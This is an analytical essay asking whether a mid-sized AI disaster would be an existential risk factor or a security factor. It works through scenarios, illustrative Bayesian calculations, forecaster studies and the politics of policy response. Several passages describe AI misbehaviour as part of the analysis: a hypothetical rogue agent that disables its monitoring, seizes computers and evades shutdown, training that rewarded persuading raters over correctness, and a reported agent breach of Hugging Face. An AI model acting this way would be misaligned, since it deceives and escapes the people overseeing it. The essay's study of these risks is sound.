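# Would a mid-sized AI disaster lower or raise the eventual existential risk from AI?

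## What is a mid-sized AI disaster, and why might it matter for a later, larger risk?

A mid-sized AI disaster is serious, widely felt harm that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible, and from which civilisation can recover. It might be an epidemic of a pathogen that someone built with a chatbot's help, or a blackout across half a country. People who study the dangers of AI care about the harm itself, and also about how such a disaster could change the chance that AI one day ends humanity or takes control of the future from humans. A disaster could frighten governments into imposing controls that they have so far rejected. It could also push countries to race each other in developing AI, or lead to years of rules that address the wrong problem.

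### The larger danger

Researchers call the larger danger existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* did much to establish the vocabulary, defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. According to *What is existential security*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, that could mean extinction, an irreversible collapse or an inescapable dystopia. For AI, existential risk can be defined more plainly as the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. Permanence matters more here than the number of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a catastrophe that allowed recovery. It classes a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as existential, and by its definition this would hold even if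 the regime killed few people.

The case for worrying about AI in particular starts with why humans, rather than orangutans or blackbirds, decide what happens on Earth. Ord attributes this to human intelligence and the ability to work together in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). Several companies are now trying to build systems that surpass humans in these abilities. If such systems had goals that conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to take back control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three conditions for this: the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and somebody must have deployed them where they have the access to do harm. People could also cede control passively, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety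 Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of loss of control. Other risks could arise even if humans kept control of AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the use of AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, AI-related war between great powers, and a stable global dictatorship, which a government or small group might set up by using advanced AI to seize and keep power.

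How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgement. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 percent, multiplying a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity by a 20 percent chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, are far more pessimistic and regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon. Other experts find such outcomes implausible, because they doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The effect of a disaster on existential risk is worth asking about for anyone who puts that risk at even a few percent, but hardly for someone who firmly believes such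 outcomes are implausible.

### How large is mid-sized?

A disaster is large enough to count as mid-sized once national politicians cannot ignore it, and the amount of physical damage does not reliably predict when that happens. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks from before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field took much notice. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast, and the White House intervened.

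The upper bound on a mid-sized disaster is that humanity can recover from it, and this bound is very high. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is still below the existential threshold. Discussing extreme climate change in the interview, Ord thought that a planet with room for only a billion people could probably still grow and develop, since people would still know how today's technologies work. The range between the two bounds is enormous, from a few hundred deaths in one country to something worse than COVID-19, so we shouldn't expect every disaster within it to have the same political effect.

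Four examples give a sense of the range.

An AI-assisted epidemic could fall almost anywhere in this range. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to complete steps in making a pathogen that it could not have completed otherwise. An outbreak contained within one city might only just become a national political issue. One on the scale of COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, would fall well inside the range. To cross the upper bound, a disease would have to kill nearly everyone or damage societies so badly that they never rebuilt. Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

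In July 2026 hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Officials did not ask residents to change their drinking-water habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026), and whether the attackers used AI was still unconfirmed when the LessWrong post appeared. The attack was too small to count as a mid-sized disaster, but it was part of a wider campaign. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported suspicions that Iran-linked groups were involved and growing support for stricter oversight of utilities. In a mid-sized disaster of this kind, AI agents would break into many utilities at once and leave a region without electricity or clean water for weeks, with deaths in hospitals and care homes. It is hard to see how that alone could end civilisation.

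A military accident is easier to imagine now that armed forces use AI to find targets. The American military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to select targets, has an estimated 80,000 users. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and that language models made it another five times faster. Faster targeting gives an officer less time to notice that a column on the screen is a convoy of refugees or belongs to an ally. A mistaken strike that killed several hundred people would be a mid-sized disaster. If the victims were a rival power's troops, the strike could start a war, and the death toll might then exceed the upper bound for a mid-sized disaster.

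The last example is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, that acts against its own developer and kills people in the process. It might disable its monitoring, take over computers that it needs for some goal, and bring down a hospital network along the way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scale from earlier work that fits this case well. "Deviation" is minor and easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control does severe harm, but people can interrupt it. "Strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to interrupt. A mid-sized disaster of this kind would be bounded, while strict loss of control can extend to existential catastrophe. The breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a similar kind of event on a much smaller scale.

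### Misuse, accident and misalignment

These examples differ in what went wrong, which matters because people tend to fix the cause they can see. The epidemic and the attack on utilities are cases of misuse, meaning that people use an AI system as a tool to do harm, even though the system may work exactly as designed. In the military example, nobody wanted the deaths, and the software wasn't pursuing a goal that conflicted with its operators' goals. The deaths were an accident in the ordinary sense, caused by an error in a sensor or a model, or by a tired officer's mistake. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as an amplifier that makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category.

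The rogue agent is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their goals line by line, so what a system learns can differ from what they meant to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. First, the feedback can reward a stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, training a system on human ratings of its answers made it better at convincing the raters it was right, but its answers were not correct more often. Second, the system can draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both examples are harmless, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in a system able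 to hide it and resist correction.

Real events will often fit more than one category. A criminal might instruct an agent to steal from a bank, and the agent might then attack targets the criminal never named. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The labels are still useful because the categories need very different remedies. Better screening of customers would make misuse harder but would do nothing about a model with the wrong goals, which is the problem most directly related to loss of control.

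### A disaster need not warn anyone

Discussions of AI risk often use "warning shot" in place of "disaster", but the terms mean different things. A warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger is possible without being that danger, whether or not people heed it. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes. That definition makes every warning shot helpful, so it can't be used to ask whether warning shots help.

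Many disasters that fit the wider definition would not serve as warnings. Millions could die in an epidemic that AI made possible, and the public might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of it. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid company-hosted models altogether. There could also be a warning without a disaster, for example if engineers caught a model copying itself out of a laboratory.

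People who agree that AI caused a disaster may still disagree about what it means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event can jolt people into acting only if they already have a picture of the world in which it is significant. Someone who already fears losing control of AI will see the rogue agent as a small version of what they fear, while someone who has never come across the idea will see a bad software fault and think the sensible response is to sue the vendor. The same post calls hoping for a disaster callous, which seems right, because people would still have died even if the disaster lowered existential risk.

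### Risk factor or security factor?

In Ord's terms, the question is whether a mid-sized AI disaster would be an existential risk factor or a security factor. The EA Forum defines a risk factor as one that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as one that decreases it. A risk factor need not be capable of destroying humanity by itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He asks how far total existential risk would fall if such a war were ruled out for a century, and guesses about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, far more than asteroids do. The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total.

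The same test works for a mid-sized AI disaster. Take a world in which it happens, and the same world in which it does not, and compare the existential risk from then on:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{disaster}} - R_{\text{no disaster}}$$

The disaster was a risk factor if $\Delta$ is positive and a security factor, however terrible in itself, if $\Delta$ is negative. Even a small shift would matter. Starting from Ord's 10 percent for AI, a disaster that moved the figure by a tenth in either direction would change it by one percentage point, about a hundred times his estimate of the risk from all natural hazards over a century. Ord is wary of arguments that need two unlikely things to happen, since a one-in-a-hundred event that matters only alongside another one-in-a-hundred event adds very little risk. This concern applies less here, because by his own estimate the later catastrophe is not especially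 unlikely.

Writers on the subject disagree about the sign of $\Delta$, and their forecasts fall into four groups:

- Effective restraint: governments impose strict rules, perhaps a pause in building more capable systems, and safety research gets the money and time it lacked.
- Misdirected rules: governments fix the failure that everyone saw and leave the danger of losing control where it was, or even speed up AI development in the name of defence, as *Will there be warning shots?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, imagines AI companies urging after a terrorist attack with an AI-made bioweapon.
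- Racing and state takeover: rival powers blame each other, governments take command of the leading AI companies, and each side hurries for fear that the other will get there first.
- Little change: attention fades or splits along political lines before anything passes, an outcome that *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* fears in societies whose political camps no longer share the same facts.

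## How can one event both reveal a higher risk and reduce it?

The four forecasts disagree about what a disaster would cause, which is easy to confuse with what people would learn from one. Someone who hears that an AI system has killed ten thousand people will probably become more worried about AI. That is reasonable if they had thought such a thing unlikely, because the deaths are evidence of how dangerous AI already was. $\Delta$ measures only how much the disaster itself raises or lowers the chance of a later catastrophe.

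### Learning that the world is dangerous

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks she is equally likely to be living in either of two worlds. In one, advanced AI is hard to control and existential risk is 30 percent. In the other, it is easier to control and the risk is 5 percent. Her overall estimate is therefore 17.5 percent, leaving aside any response to a disaster. A mid-sized disaster has a 40 percent chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in the safer one.

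Then a disaster happens. Out of 100 dangerous worlds and 100 safer ones, we would expect 40 disasters in the first group and 10 in the second, so four disasters in five happen in dangerous worlds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{disaster}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

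Her estimate of existential risk rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 25 percent, because she has learned that she probably lives in the dangerous world. So far, the disaster itself hasn't changed the risk.

Suppose governments respond to the disaster in a way that cuts the risk by a fifth, whichever world she is in. Her estimate falls from 25 to 20 percent, which is still above the 17.5 percent she started with, even though the disaster reduced the risk. The response would have to cut the risk by 30 percent to bring her estimate back to 17.5 percent.

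A period without a disaster would also have been evidence, lowering the probability of the dangerous world to 40 percent and her estimate to 15 percent. The response to the disaster removed five percentage points of risk. Her forecast is still five points higher with a disaster (20 percent) than without one (15 percent), but that difference does not mean the disaster added risk.

An event can also have a large effect while adding little evidence. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, Americans already knew about Soviet scientific progress before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. The launch made them see what that progress meant, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds US research, had tripled.

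### Why expert forecasts do not settle the matter

Researchers have asked forecasters how a disaster would change their estimates, but the answers combine what the disaster would reveal about the risk with how it would change the risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned group were AI specialists, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records of prediction. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if a particular event happened by 2030, and the researchers calculated the implied probability if it did not. Their definition of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, was narrower than the one used here.

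One question was about a single disaster in which an AI system caused more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. Another was about two escalating disasters. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, had to be ten times as large by the same measure. Participants spent about ten minutes answering each question, and later spent about an hour on the second question.

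| Question | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster, 10 minutes | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.1% |
| Two escalating disasters, 10 minutes | 37% / 23.3% | 0.32% / 0.1% |
| Two escalating disasters, 1 hour | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |

These figures are medians. When participants had an hour to think, the concerned group's median moved the other way, so that disasters were associated with lower existential risk. This is weak evidence, because only seven concerned participants answered the longer version, and they split four to three. The sceptics were less divided, and eight of the 11 would have raised their estimates.

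Even a much larger sample would not fix the main problem, which is that the question is ambiguous. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean "how much would this event change the risk, all else equal?" or "what would you believe about the risk in a world where this event had happened?" They judged from the written explanations that most participants had answered the second, so they drew few conclusions about whether participants thought an event would itself be good or bad. They give the example of new AI regulations, which might reduce risk but still be an alarming sign if governments passed them only because AI had become frightening.

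This may explain much of the gap between the two groups. The median sceptic gave the escalating disasters a 0.25 percent chance, so seeing them happen would overturn much of what the sceptics believed about AI. The concerned group's median was 5 percent, so they had less to learn from the disasters, and the expected response could affect their answers more. The two groups could agree completely about the effect and still change their forecasts in opposite directions. One sceptic did consider the response. He compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when AI does something bad, and said that a bad event would therefore not be enough to raise his forecast.

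Evidence of dangerous abilities can also lower someone's estimate of the risk. Participants in the study considered a scenario in which safety testers found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant would have cut their estimate from 60 percent to 3 percent. They reasoned that a hostile system would be unlikely to reveal such abilities before it could win, so a system that did reveal them was probably on our side. Another participant thought the finding would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and did not know what the net effect would be.

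A later study by the same institute suggests how much forecasters care about the response to a disaster. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the answer to each of a set of questions would be expected to shift forecasts of human extinction from AI. For the eight forecasters who rated the questions, the most informative one was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Someone who learned that both had happened would know more about the danger and about society's ability to deal with it.

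### The effect on its own

To estimate $\Delta$, we have to hold the underlying danger fixed and consider only what the disaster changes. We assume an existential risk of 10 percent without a disaster and assign each of the four responses a probability and a multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5 means the response halves the risk, and 1.0 means it leaves the risk unchanged. These numbers are again illustrative.

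| Response | Probability | Multiplier | Reason for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective restraint | 25% | 0.5 | Safety work gets more time |
| Misdirected rules | 40% | 1.0 | The danger of losing control stays where it was |
| Racing and state takeover | 25% | 1.4 | Rivals give up safety for speed |
| Little change | 10% | 1.0 | Nothing important passes |

The risk after a disaster is then

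$$10\% \times (0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.40 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 1.4 + 0.10 \times 1.0) = 9.75\%$$

so $\Delta$ is minus a quarter of a percentage point. On these numbers the disaster is a security factor, though only just.

The 10 percent baseline is one of several public estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy. The sign of $\Delta$ doesn't depend on the baseline, because the calculation multiplies any baseline by 0.975. (The calculation fails for very high baselines, since 1.4 times 80 percent is more than 100 percent.) Two people who disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree about whether a disaster would help. The probability of the disaster doesn't matter here either, though it was essential to the first example.

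A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate these numbers reliably. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about forecasts of extinction, and the multipliers above have even less support, so nobody should treat 9.75 percent as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions determine the answer.

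Changing one assumption at a time gives the values at which the disaster would leave the risk exactly where it was:

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for effective restraint | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Multiplier for misdirected rules | 1.0 | about 1.06 |
| Multiplier for racing and state takeover | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Multiplier for little change | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Probability of restraint, with misdirected rules taking up the difference | 25% | 20% |
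| Probability of racing, with misdirected rules taking up the difference | 25% | about 31% |

The probabilities of the possible responses add up to 100 percent, so if one becomes less likely, another must become more likely. If restraint became less likely and racing became more likely by the same amount, a shift of less than three percentage points would cancel the benefit.

If the risk stays the same under misdirected rules and under little change, whether the disaster lowers or raises it depends on whether restraint removes more risk than racing adds, after weighting each by its probability. Restraint removes 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, of the risk, and racing adds 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. Someone who raised the chance of racing to 40 percent, and lowered the chance of misdirected rules to match, would get a risk of 10.35 percent. Giving that extra chance to restraint instead would result in 9 percent.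 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers one theoretical argument for a high racing multiplier. In its model, a warning shot speeds up the race if the competitors each trust themselves more than their rivals.

The total is most sensitive to the multiplier for misdirected rules, because they are the most likely response. If such rules made existential risk just 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, the disaster would become a risk factor. That could happen if the rules also allowed AI companies to rush ahead on defensive systems, as *If Anyone Builds It* warns. Misdirected rules might also do some good by accident, and a multiplier of 0.9 would lower the total to 9.35 percent.

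The calculation also leaves out the disaster's direct damage to trust and institutions. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) warns that a severe enough catastrophe could put civilisation on a worse long-term path. If that damage raised existential risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point, it would outweigh the benefit in this example.

### Compared with what?

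The 10 percent baseline has to describe the same world without the disaster, including everything that would have happened in the meantime. Using today's laws and level of concern instead would wrongly assume that neither would change without a disaster.

Concern about AI can grow quickly without a disaster. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. His post accusing the leading labs of gambling with people's lives drew over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a sudden public panic over the odds that AI researchers give for human extinction. The EA Forum has a separate term, "warning sign", for anything that increases concern about an existential risk, including a persuasive book. Six concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates while it ran, and three of them cited as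 a reason the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One estimate fell from 60 to 30 percent.

Suppose that without a disaster, growing concern would have reduced the risk from today's 10 percent to 9.5 percent. If the risk after a disaster is 9.75 percent, the disaster has raised it by a quarter of a percentage point, even though the risk is lower than it is today. A disaster might also bring forward rules that would otherwise have passed three years later, but then its only benefit is having those rules three years earlier. Conversely, if public interest would have faded and governments would have repealed the few rules they had, the risk without a disaster would be above 10 percent, and the same response to a disaster would look more valuable.

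It also matters why the disaster did not happen in the comparison world. If better safety testing prevented it, that testing might also reduce the later risk, and we would then be blaming the disaster for a difference that existed before it. The fairest comparison is with a world that had the same AI systems and governments but avoided the disaster by luck, perhaps because an attacker's computer failed.

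### A lower risk would not make the disaster good

$\Delta$ includes only the later existential risk, not the people the disaster kills. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save about 20 million lives in expectation. Someone who cared only about expected deaths might therefore make the ugly argument that a disaster that killed ten thousand people was justified.

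But the deaths would be certain, while the 20 million depends on a guess that restraint has a 25 percent chance rather than a 20 percent one. The bargain also assumes that only a disaster can bring about restraint. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that the way to make a warning shot effective is to convince people of the risk using existing evidence, which people worried about AI should be doing anyway. If they succeed, nobody has to die to bring about restraint. Even if the calculation were reliable and there were no other way, letting people die to frighten the survivors would still be a terrible wrong to those who died.

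## Why might a disaster bring strict rules, a pause and more safety work?

The worked example gave effective restraint a 25 percent chance. Hope for that outcome depends on five steps. First, people must notice the disaster. Second, they must take it as evidence about advanced AI in general, not only about the criminal or company involved. Third, they must want AI development restrained. Fourth, governments must turn that demand into binding rules or money for safety research. Fifth, the rules and funding must last after news coverage fades.

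Each step has to follow from the one before, so the chances multiply. If every step had the same chance, that chance would have to be about 76 percent for the whole sequence to reach 25 percent:

$$0.76^5 \approx 0.25$$

If each step has a 70 percent chance, the whole sequence has only a 17 percent chance, and the disaster in the example reduces existential risk only if that chance is above 20 percent. Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still expect the sequence to fail. The calculation somewhat understates the chance of restraint, though, because it assumes there is only one route to it. A few frightened leaders might act without waiting for the public to demand it.

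### Do people notice?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a problem up the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, and they can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones. An AI disaster would have to reveal such future harms to serve as a warning shot.

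The term "focusing event" goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who applied it to a politician's personal experience as well as to a plane crash. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. Later researchers mostly kept the narrower sense of a sudden, unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda".

A blackout caused by AI agents would easily fit the narrow definition, but an AI-assisted epidemic might not. COVID-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the American national media, but it built up over weeks and months, and its effects on policy differed from those that usually follow a sudden disaster. Still, this step is the most likely of the five to hold, because a mid-sized disaster is by definition one that national politicians cannot ignore, though it is uncertain whether they would notice AI's part in it.

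### Do they take it as evidence about advanced AI?

The best evidence on how far a demonstration of danger would move informed sceptics comes from a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out what would change their minds. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the participants who were concerned about AI, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, arguing online and talking by video, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Hardly anyone was converted, and the median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25 to 20 percent in the concerned group and from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's case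 well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Of the cruxes due to be settled by 2030, the one expected to bring the two groups closest together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
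|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if not | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely, the researchers expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

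The small expected changes in these estimates are partly a matter of arithmetic, so they are less discouraging than they look for anyone who hopes a disaster will change people's minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because that alone would push today's estimate above 0.1 percent. People also don't have to reach 25 percent to support strict rules. One of the sceptics thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high". On that view, a tenfold rise to 1 percent would be enough to justify strict rules.

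The sceptics' reasoning also supports this step. They generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI risk, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them. These demonstrations did not have to involve deaths, as two escalating disasters would have raised their median estimate only slightly more than METR's test results would.

People will be able to dispute what a disaster demonstrates, however, and they trust their own side's interpreters. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether prominent alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6 percent if those researchers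 did and 32 percent if they didn't. The sceptics' median would be the same either way. If the only people who call a disaster a sign of worse to come are those who were already saying so, it may persuade few others.

Past accuracy also gives no clear reason to trust superforecasters over subject specialists, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* revisited forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall.

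Twenty-two people paid to think carefully about AI are a poor guide to how a parliament would behave in the week after a disaster, when politicians would have much less time to think and would hear from people who wanted something from them. Birkland points out that an event gives advocates of a policy better rhetorical material, but he is wary of the attractive idea that it also clears up ambiguity and so speeds the adoption of policies that address the real problem.

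### Do they want restraint?

A disaster might bring these changes because governments find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than a predicted one. Before a disaster, a minister who wants to restrict AI has to impose definite costs on companies and their customers to prevent something many of her colleagues think will never happen. Afterwards, she can say that it has happened and must not happen again. Fewer people will ask her for proof, and colleagues who oppose her risk being blamed for the next disaster.

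A demonstrated failure also makes it easier to know what to regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier lab Anthropic, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. By his account, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules written then might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, partly to gather evidence for stricter rules later.

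Amodei's position over 2026 shows how evidence can change the view of someone whose support for stronger rules depends on it. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be needed. That would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that might work. Until then he wanted limited rules. He worried that government action could destroy economic value and coerce people whose doubts might turn out to be right. He also blamed extreme demands in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that had left politicians more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks.

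By June he thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He now wanted compulsory outside testing of the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He did not call for anything stronger, but said the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear material than aircraft.

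In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the essay had a three-part plan, and that Anthropic had committed to the first part whether or not anyone else did. The breach did far less harm than a mid-sized disaster would, but it made Amodei fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

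So within nine months one of the industry's most influential people went from supporting limited rules to supporting a general slowdown. We shouldn't expect the same of everyone, since Amodei had worried about these dangers for a decade and had said beforehand what would change his mind. A legislator who has never thought about losing control of AI has set no such condition. Amodei's shift is also evidence against the view that only a disaster can change minds, because a model's abilities and a fairly small incident were enough to change his.

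Many people may already be ready to be frightened of AI, as the alarm of September 2026 suggests, since it followed a resignation and a viral post rather than a mass killing. But people can fear AI without being willing to give anything up to restrain it. A disaster could make the issue urgent enough to decide votes, and that may be its most important contribution at this stage. It could equally make people want revenge on whoever was responsible, or better AI defences.

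### Does the demand become binding?

Kingdon's best-known idea is the policy window, a usually short period when a measure that had been politically impossible can suddenly pass. In his account, a window opens when three largely separate streams in government come together: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in office. A disaster supplies the problem and changes the mood, but a proposal has to be ready.

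On AI, several now are. Alongside his June essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal for testing frontier models, and in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed it with principles for wider legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's
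- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people
- pacing the frontier as a whole

A government that wanted to act in the month after a disaster could now start from a list like this, which was hardly possible in 2023.

Demand and a proposal may still not be enough to bring about a pause. When Amodei called for a slowdown, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him but governments were struggling to agree on how to balance safety and innovation. A voluntary slowdown falls short of a pause because nobody enforces it, and any firm that fears being overtaken can drop out. Downes quotes a statement in which Anthropic says that one lab stopping alone would change little except who was in the lead. Downes also doubts whether Amodei's measures would address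 the danger Amodei describes.

The participants in the 2023 study had low expectations of a real pause. One question asked about an enforced international agreement, by 2030, to stop AI research and development for at least six months. The median chance was 5 percent in the concerned group and 3 percent among the sceptics. We can use the concerned group's figure to get a rough ceiling on how often they could expect a disaster to lead to a pause. They gave a 17 percent chance to the study's single-disaster scenario. Suppose one person held both median views, and suppose that a pause could come about only after such a disaster. Then

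$$P(\text{pause} \mid \text{disaster}) = \frac{0.05}{0.17} \approx 29\%$$

The figure is lower if some pauses would happen without a disaster. These were ten-minute forecasts from 2023, long before any frontier lab's chief executive was asking for a slowdown, and someone forecasting today might well think a pause more likely. But even people very worried about AI did not expect a disaster to lead to a pause.

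The concerned group thought milder rules were much more likely. Their median forecast gave an 80 percent chance that the US would require developers to test AI systems before deployment by 2030 (the sceptics' median was 10 percent). But the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 21 percent both with and without this requirement. This suggests that a disaster could lead to binding legislation and still leave existential risk about the same. With the six-month pause, their forecast was 9 percent, against about 22 percent without it, though part of that difference may again reflect what a pause would reveal rather than what it would do.

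Money for safety research is probably easier to get than a pause. Companies have no reason to fight it, and politicians can announce it within days. But a larger budget is of limited use if researchers don't also get enough time to finish their work before the systems they study are out of date.

### Do the rules last?

The main reason for doubt is what the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle, a pattern he described in 1972 in American concern for the environment. At first, specialists worry about a problem but the public takes little interest. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with optimism that society can fix the problem if it tries. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Their interest declines, a newer problem takes its place, and the old one gets only occasional attention from then on. Simonpoli (2023) explains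 that attention seldom stays on one issue long enough to produce the pressure for effective change, even when the problem is crucial.

Downs thought problems were especially likely to go through this cycle when most people do not suffer from them directly and the arrangements that cause them bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. AI after a mid-sized disaster could fit that description fairly well. A blackout in one region would leave most of the country unaffected, and people everywhere would still use AI at work and own shares in the companies that make it. A year later, opponents of restraint might be able to point to a delayed medicine or a lost contract, while nobody could point to a catastrophe that the rules had prevented.

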